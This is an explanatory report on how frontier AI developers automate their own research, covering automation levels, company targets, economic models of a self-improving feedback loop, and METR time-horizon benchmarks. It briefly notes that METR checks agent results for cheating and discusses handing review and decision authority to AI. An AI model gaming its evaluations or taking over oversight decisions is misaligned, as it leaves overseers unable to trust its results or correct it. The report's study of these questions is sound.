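# Automation of AI research inside companies: the evidence and the consequences for industry structure

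## What AI research automation means and who does the research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of building and improving AI systems. A small example is a researcher asking a chatbot for ideas worth testing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the far end of the range, where teams of artificial researchers carry out every stage of a project. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a looser definition that includes any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI research and development.

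Much of this activity takes place inside a few companies known as frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called parameters. In a process called a training run, a cluster of computers adjusts these parameters step by step to make the model better at predicting text or solving tasks with checkable answers. Large training runs are very expensive, so much of an AI researcher's job is testing changes cheaply on small models to find out which are worth including in a large run.

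### The layers of the industry

Frontier developers sit in the middle of a chain of companies. Chipmakers such as Nvidia design the processors needed for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. Cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, house the chips in data centres and rent out the computing capacity, or compute. Frontier developers use compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers. They compete with open-weight developers, such as Zhipu and DeepSeek in China, which publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Other firms sell the developers data and tools. Mechanize, for example, makes training datasets intended to allow the complete automation of software engineering, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Application companies build products on models mostly trained by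 others. One of them, Cursor, became one of the fastest-growing startups ever by selling a coding assistant. Some firms play several of these roles. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains frontier models and sells applications.

### Origins of the idea

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

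For decades, no working system did what the argument described. Automated machine learning provided a narrow example in the 2010s, when researchers at Google and elsewhere wrote programs that tried many neural network designs or training settings and kept the best. People still defined the range of options and the measure of success.

Coding agents widened the scope of automation. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) sorts automated research systems by their autonomy. It groups coding agents such as SWE-agent and OpenHands with more ambitious systems such as The AI Scientist, which joins the stages of a research project into one pipeline. According to the paper, AI does real research work in all of these systems, while people keep the authority to accept or reject the result.

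Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same shift inside the company. Until 2023, staff wrote their code and documents themselves. For the next two years, they copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. From 2025, agents could write and edit whole files, and they now run code on their own and delegate hours of work to other agents.

### From an idea to a training run

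Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks, using a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. That database is too coarse for AI research. For example, the first task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than sixty tasks of its own, in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts the same phases to classify what the company's agents do.

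To see how they fit together, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more if near-identical web pages were removed from its training data.

- **Decide.** The team has twenty other ideas and a fixed share of the cluster. Someone has to judge that this one merits a week or two of compute.
- **Design.** The researcher turns the hunch into an experiment: two small models of the same size, trained with the same compute on different data, and a test for both afterwards. The plan also has to specify how similar two pages must be before one of them goes.
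- **Build.** This is the code and the data. The researcher writes the filter, produces the cleaned dataset and programs the test.
- **Run.** The two training runs start, and somebody watches them, because machines fail and training can become unstable halfway through. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring a large run involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Epoch AI also puts under this heading the work of keeping the clusters healthy and the service to customers running.
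- **Analyze.** The model trained on cleaned data scores higher. Is the gap larger than chance variation? Did the filter remove anything useful, and would the gain survive in a model a hundred times the size?
- **Communicate.** The researcher writes up the result, and colleagues weigh it against rival proposals.

If they find the result persuasive, they repeat the cycle with a larger test. An idea that keeps working eventually enters the core training run for the company's next model, where it has to work alongside every other accepted change. OpenAI describes its own process similarly and adds that a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop.

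The phases take different amounts of time. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses came fast and implementation was slow. That made building and running the obvious phases to automate first. Anthropic says its staff still outperform its models mostly in deciding and analyzing: judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

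A list of research tasks describes how people do research, and Epoch AI concedes that AI systems might make progress in entirely different ways. They may also not need to do some of the tasks. For example, agents with a better way to exchange findings would not have to write memos to each other.

### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI rated each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and the levels are now called AL0 to AL5. Anthropic illustrates AL4 with a data pipeline (software that prepares data for later use) that breaks down overnight. 吕 (2026) recounts the example in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The table below shows the same job at all six levels; the examples other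 than AL4 are invented.

| Level | Division of work | The broken pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs, finds the fault and repairs it |
| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but does not change how the work gets done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a few lines of the repair, and the engineer checks and inserts them |
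| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer picks a likely cause, has an agent write the repair and then the tests, and puts them together |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer hands over the failure report and asks for a fix. The agent finds the cause, writes and tests the repair, reruns the pipeline and writes an explanation |
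| AL5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the failure and repairs it before anyone arrives |

By August 2026 about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work had reached AL4, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and 吕 reports that Anthropic says the same about the boundary between AL3 and AL4. Any figure for the share of work that AI "leads" depends on that boundary, so it is subjective too.

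A level also describes a single task, and levels vary considerably between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026) gives the developers' ratings, on a similar scale, of their own work on an openly released model for mathematics and search. They rated experimentation and deployment at level 4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2 and never rose above 3. The paper stresses that these levels describe autonomy, not productivity or the quality of the output. Scales also differ between sources. The one in *AutoResearch AI* ends at level 4 and depends heavily on who has the authority to validate a result, so a "level 4" rating means little unless the scale is named.

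### Partial automation and recursive self-improvement

At AL1 to AL4, automation is partial because a person still directs or approves the work. Recursive self-improvement is a different process in which AI systems design and develop their own successors, which then do the same. In its full form, it happens without human direction.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide what people would have to give up into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions. They consider the transfer complete only once AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do all three. A company's systems might be able to run the whole process but lack the authority, for example because a person must approve every large training run. Pistillo and colleagues also allow for a weaker form of self-improvement that occurs while people remain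 involved, which is one reason two commentators can agree on the facts but disagree about whether self-improvement has begun.

Partial automation may be enough to accelerate AI progress substantially. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and objected that the company's argument missed this possibility.

Acceleration here means how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period. Labour uplift means how many times faster researchers get their work done with AI than without it. The two differ because research needs compute as well as labour. Suppose the researcher with the data filter used to need seven days to prepare the experiment and now needs one, while the training runs still take ten. Preparation is seven times as fast, but the whole project takes 11 days instead of 17, which is only about one and a half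 times as fast. Neither figure measures how much the project improves the next model.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes that AI multiplies labour by five if it helps the company as much as having its employees run five times faster. Research may not then go five times faster, according to the post. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns the acceleration of AI R&D itself, so it needs evidence of how quickly the company's models improve as well as how quickly its staff work.

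### The companies' targets

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It meant a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met this goal, though Fortune (2026) noted that it was judging by its own metrics. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

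Both targets are more modest than the word "automated" suggests. An intern of this kind needs someone to give it a well-defined task. OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It also describes the 2028 researcher as working under human supervision, which sounds closer to AL4 than to AL5. The company writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that a rapid version is not necessarily an outcome to pursue.

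Its competitors have been vaguer about timing. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic gives no date in *When AI builds itself*, but says that full recursive self-improvement, while not inevitable, could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In China, Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said in September 2026 that full self-improvement remained distant, but that a self-improvement loop had begun. An agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of deploying a related model on Chinese-made chips in two weeks.

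Investors are part of the audience for these statements. 吕 reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has called recursive self-improvement a core rationale for capital spending on AI, because current revenue does not support the amount being invested but not making the bet would be unwise. This is a reason to check the targets against other evidence, though not to disbelieve them.

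### The weak claim and the strong claim

Discussions of AI research automation often include two claims. The weak claim is that AI speeds up researchers, who still choose the problems and judge the results. The strong claim is that AI replaces researchers, so a developer could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its compute allows.

Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought told Transformer that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the field's biggest innovations today, whereas a company with an equally able AI system could run thousands or millions of copies. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a commentary from the early months of this automation, forecasts that each frontier developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. Developers now compete fiercely for researchers, and Meta reportedly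 offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure them from its rivals. If the strong claim is true, competition for researchers would matter much less and competition for chips would matter more.

Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about what to expect, and some saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop's report still treats highly automated research as a potential source of major strategic surprise and calls for preparation now.

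Much of the disagreement is about the part of the job that people still do. If choosing the right problem is what advances the field, a system that only executes well remains an assistant. Anthropic responds that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even a model that never acquired good research judgment would let each person direct far more work. This argument is reasonable, but it supports only the weak claim. The strong claim also requires that judgment be another skill that models lack at first and later learn, and Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it.

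Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gave other reasons for scepticism in 2025. Erdil told Transformer that models were then "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. The intern that OpenAI described a year later has made that assessment out of date. Erdil also argued that automating research alone would not bring enormous gains in capability, because chips and energy are in short supply. That objection still applies to better agents, which need chips both to run and to test ideas.

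## The feedback loop in theory and what could slow it

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could reinforce itself. It could also slow down, because discoveries usually take more effort as a field matures. Economists have studied these opposing effects in other industries for decades, and most theoretical work on AI research automation adapts their models.

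### From research to capability

A developer can make a model more capable by training it with more compute or by using the same compute better. Researchers express a software improvement as a compute multiplier. If cleaner data lets a model reach a given score with a third of the training compute it used to need, the multiplier is three. The product of all the multipliers so far is the developer's software efficiency, and:

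effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that triples both has nine times as much. Capability rises by roughly the same amount each time effective compute grows by a given factor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope of about 15 points per tenfold increase in effective compute on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

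Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how fast software efficiency grows. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that it grows around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2 and 50 times. Published estimates for the main stage of training run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. They vary so widely because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

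### What research effort consists of

New multipliers come from research, which needs labour to produce ideas and compute to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed of software progress as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is software efficiency, F is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplication, since two teams working at once may discover the same thing.

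The disputed part is how labour (L) and experiment compute (K) combine to make F. The simplest answer is the Cobb-Douglas form, named after the two men who applied it to American manufacturing in the 1920s:

F = K^a × L^(1 − a)

If labour and compute matter equally, a is one half. Increasing labour a hundredfold with the same compute then increases research effort tenfold, and another hundredfold increase in labour raises it tenfold again. More labour can always make up for missing compute, but it takes a lot of labour to do so.

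The constant-elasticity form is more general:

F = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily labour and compute can replace each other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can advance research almost by itself. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute limits the speed of research however much labour the company adds. Tom Davidson calculated such limits in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), giving labour and compute equal weight.

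| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Greatest possible speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | about 30 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

A modest error in σ therefore changes the forecast greatly. If σ is 0.71, unlimited AI labour would make software progress about six times as fast, but if it is 0.91, the ceiling on the speedup is so high that other obstacles would probably limit progress first.

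### Why the threshold is one

Most researchers studying this feedback loop try to estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far. If a company doubles that total and its software becomes four times as efficient, r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research, the company buys no more chips, and testing ideas is never the constraint. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose also that the latest doubling of cumulative research effort took a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work.

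- If r is 1, the AI workforce has doubled too, so the next doubling also takes a year.
- If r is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.
- If r is 0.5, the workforce has grown only 1.4 times, so the next doubling takes about 17 months and progress slows.

If r is above 1, progress speeds up even without more compute, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. The acceleration would end at some physical or mathematical limit, but r alone does not show how far away that limit is.

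Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares efficiency, which grows about 2.5 times a year, with research staff, which grows about 2.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms of those rates is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also collects other central estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

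These figures are not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), acknowledge that their work and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 study. The estimates also depend on the assumed rate of software progress. Some assume that efficiency triples each year, and using Ho's tenfold figure instead would roughly double r. All of the estimates come from a period when compute grew quickly alongside staff. Any progress that came from the extra compute makes r look higher than it would be with compute fixed.

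### Amdahl's law

The argument for treating r as the threshold assumes full automation. While people still do part of the work, Amdahl's law applies. This rule from computer engineering says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

If AI makes 80 hours of a 100-hour project go ten times faster, those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. This is the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.5 and weights of 20% and 80%.

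The fivefold limit on the speedup holds only while AI can't do 20% of the work. If AI learns to do three-quarters of that work, the limit rises to twentyfold. Researchers can also reorganize a project so that it needs less of the work that AI can't do, for example by replacing one large experiment with several small ones.

Automation statistics are hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate almost all its research tasks and see little acceleration, because one activity, such as setting research direction, still depends on people. Automating that activity might then speed up progress greatly while barely changing the share of tasks automated.

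### Working backwards from a doubling

In November 2026, after METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ajeya Cotra ran the model in reverse to estimate how much faster researchers must be working to produce that result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that investigation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the estimate in three steps.

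AI progress comes from both software and training compute, and AI researchers do not make training compute grow faster. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore requires software to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that software improvements, measured as compute multipliers, must arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

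If training compute normally supplies half of all progress, software's contribution has to triple, from half a unit to one and a half, for total progress to double. If training compute supplies a third, software's contribution has to rise to 2.5 times its normal level. Ho's estimate for software, combined with the usual estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year, gives a factor of about 2.7. This step seems sound as long as training compute did not grow unusually fast.

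Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

This step is much more sensitive to the assumptions. If labour has two-thirds of the weight, the same speed-up needs an uplift of only about 3 to 5. If labour has one-third, the range is 8 to 27. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71, the range is roughly 5 to 22. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because the ceiling in the table above is 2. So if the doubling is real and came from AI labour, it is some evidence against the tightest compute bottlenecks.

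Diminishing returns could slow the feedback loop, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months of acceleration, the necessary uplift may be about 10, though much more or much less is plausible.

The growth equation implies that this correction could be larger. Suppose human labour and experiment compute each triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and multipliers arrive twice as fast as before. To sustain that pace, the AI uplift would have to triple every six months, rising from 4 to 12 in the first six months. If multipliers arrive three times as fast, the uplift would have to triple every three months. An uplift of 10 is therefore consistent with the lower end of Cotra's range and a recent start to the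 acceleration. If AI had driven the whole acceleration for a full year, the uplift implied by the equation would be considerably higher.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic staff report informally. This is weak support, because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. An uplift of 10 would be worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, because larger teams lose time to coordination.

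A final assumption is that labour caused the doubling. Companies also spend billions on training data, and better data raises software efficiency without anyone working faster. If such spending caused part of the acceleration, a smaller uplift would explain the rest. According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require the uplift to grow even faster than it must to keep progress at double its old pace.

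### The dispute over compute

The threshold of 1 for r applies only if testing never limits progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula and compute stays fixed, Whitfill and Wu's conditions imply that r must exceed 2, which is above most of the central estimates. If labour and compute are complements, φ must exceed 1, a far stricter condition that means ideas get easier to find. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, a scenario Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

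Erdil's objection about scarce chips, which Erdil and Matthew Barnett also pressed in 2025, has an economic version in an Epoch AI post that Davidson quotes at length. The post concedes that there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses economists' estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

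Davidson objects mainly to applying findings from manufacturing studies to AI research. The studies cover factories in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the company's best. AI researchers also routinely test ideas in small-scale experiments, which a washing-machine factory, for example, cannot do.

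Eth and Davidson add that software improvements reduce the compute each experiment needs. When a model takes half as much compute to train, the same cluster can test twice as many ideas. If the number of experiments rises in step with software efficiency, both inputs to research grow, and the threshold for r falls back from 2 to 1.

The counterargument is that small experiments may not be enough, because a technique that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Developers therefore need tests close to the size of their biggest training runs. Those runs become more ambitious as software improves, so a cluster can fit in no more of them than before. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has already fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress. This is a strong argument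 against a hard limit, but it does not show that developers can do without such tests.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data. They collected wages, headcounts, chip rental prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, companies should shift heavily towards compute as it becomes cheaper relative to wages. The result depended entirely on how they defined the compute input:

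- Using the raw quantity of research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. Compute became much cheaper and companies used much more of it, which suggests that the inputs are strong substitutes.
- Using the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements. Experiments of that size became more expensive faster than wages rose.

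Both estimates are very uncertain, because they rest on 27 observations and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although the second estimate depends on that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. If that is closer to the truth, the assumed ratio was badly wrong.

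Ho raises a different problem, about training compute. Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. In experiments that Ho reviews, a modern Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design called an LSTM at a small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. At the scale of recent frontier models, the extrapolated gain exceeds 20,000 times, and most of it comes from two innovations. Much of the apparent progress from new discoveries may therefore come from a few old ones, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. With training compute fixed, those benefits would stop growing.

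Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a team at the University of Chicago, reaches a similar conclusion from past research. It reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

This is not decisive, for two reasons. The figure of 20,000 applies to a scale about 100,000 times larger than the experiments behind it reached. The pattern may also reflect incentives. Cunningham and colleagues observe that companies that expected to have ever more compute had little reason to look for ideas that work without it. A company running automated researchers on a fixed cluster would have a strong reason to look for such ideas.

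The two sides' probability estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of software progress on the same scale.

### Economists' models from 2026

In 2026, economists began to replace the assumption of full automation with quantities that could be measured now. Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop as a chain of three responses: how much software efficiency rises with research effort, how much capability rises with software efficiency, and how much research effort rises with capability. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three is greater than 1.

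They put the first response at about 1 and take the second from the ECI slope described earlier. The loop then sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Claude models 16 ECI points apart. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with the newer generation of tools, while evidence for the older generation showed no clear gain. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, below the threshold.

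Even 9% is probably too high. Staff may exaggerate, and a fourfold gain in labour is less than a fourfold gain in research effort because experiment compute has not quadrupled. If labour and compute are weighted equally, effort only doubles, which is about 4% per point. But these figures are averages over a period in which AI went from marginally useful to very useful, so the latest points may be worth far more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

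In their model, the acceleration could also stop or stay narrow. AI might rapidly improve the low-level code that runs on chips, but code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up briefly, then stall until other things improved. AI might also become very good at the optimization problems involved in training models without improving as much at other work. Over longer periods, another feedback loop could ease the shortage of compute, as better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

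The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work that a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

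An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing time for the tasks it can already do, but people remain the bottleneck on the rest, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing time.

To estimate capability growth, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with 50% success. Tadepalli combines the growth of that horizon with data on how long tasks take people, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return on efficiency, as mentioned earlier, is 1.07.

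Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The paper also leaves out limits on experiment and training compute, the central concern of Whitfill and Wu and of Ho, so the true odds may well be lower. The more useful result is that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

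The two papers are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends continued.

### Where the experts disagree

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how research works.

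The workshop's report describes four such scenarios. In the first, AI automates a growing share of research, productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, and each bottleneck is overcome before it slows progress much. In the second, automation spreads just as widely, but discoveries become harder to make so quickly that capabilities level off anyway. In the third, which follows Amdahl's law, some tasks remain hard to automate and limit the overall pace of research. In the fourth, which the report calls the expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may move very fast while people remain central to it.

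The first two correspond to values of r above and below 1. The other two concern whether AI can ever take over all of the work, a question that r does not cover.

Participants also disagreed about what automated research would mean outside the companies. Some thought it obvious that an AI system able to do AI research could do most other things. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* supports the first view. It argues that AI could design a learning method that needs little data, and that this method would work on real-world tasks, much as human learning evolved for hunting but also works for physics.

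New evidence may not settle these arguments, because each camp can explain away results that favour the other. At the time of the workshop, models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame immature software tools. Similarly, rapid automation of coding could be the start of a general trend, or it could happen only because coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

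Some observations would still favour one view over another. If researchers keep moving into new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that would support the expanding-pie view. If companies give more of their compute to experiments that AI designed, they probably trust AI's judgment in a part of the job that sceptics expect to remain human. A steady rise in compute multipliers without a matching rise in staff or chips would be the most direct sign of a strong feedback loop. CSET warns that evidence on the hardest tasks, such as setting research strategy, may arrive only shortly before full automation.

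Experiments could test the compute bottleneck sooner. Ho and Whitfill called for them in a November 2025 article for Epoch AI, arguing that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a developer randomly assign different amounts of labour and experiment compute to its teams and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, labour and compute are complements, and a developer with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for chips.

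## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research AI can already do. Evaluators and developers test this by giving an agent a task, tools and a budget, letting it work alone, and comparing its results with people's. The tests differ mainly in how much people decide beforehand. The most restricted tests give the agent working code and a number to improve, while the most open ones require it to come up with an idea, design the experiments and interpret the results. Agents now usually match or beat skilled people on tasks with a fixed goal, but they usually fall short on open-ended ones.

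### Time horizons

To calculate time horizons, METR first measures how long its tasks take skilled people. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

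METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR checks the results for cheating and fits a curve to the success rates. The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which P is 50%. The parameter β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

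The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

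In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. In early 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was also running out of hard tasks. It had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks that January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

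In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the range in November with harder tasks that still have checkable answers. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

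The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that stretches all the horizons by the same factor leaves the trend unchanged. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

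If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are. The latest models' horizons would then be too low, which could bias the growth rate. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

The bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. They come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check. The human times also come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the code would often be faster. Horizons can be far shorter in other kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For real work, the technology writer Ramez Naam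 (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones at an 80% success rate.

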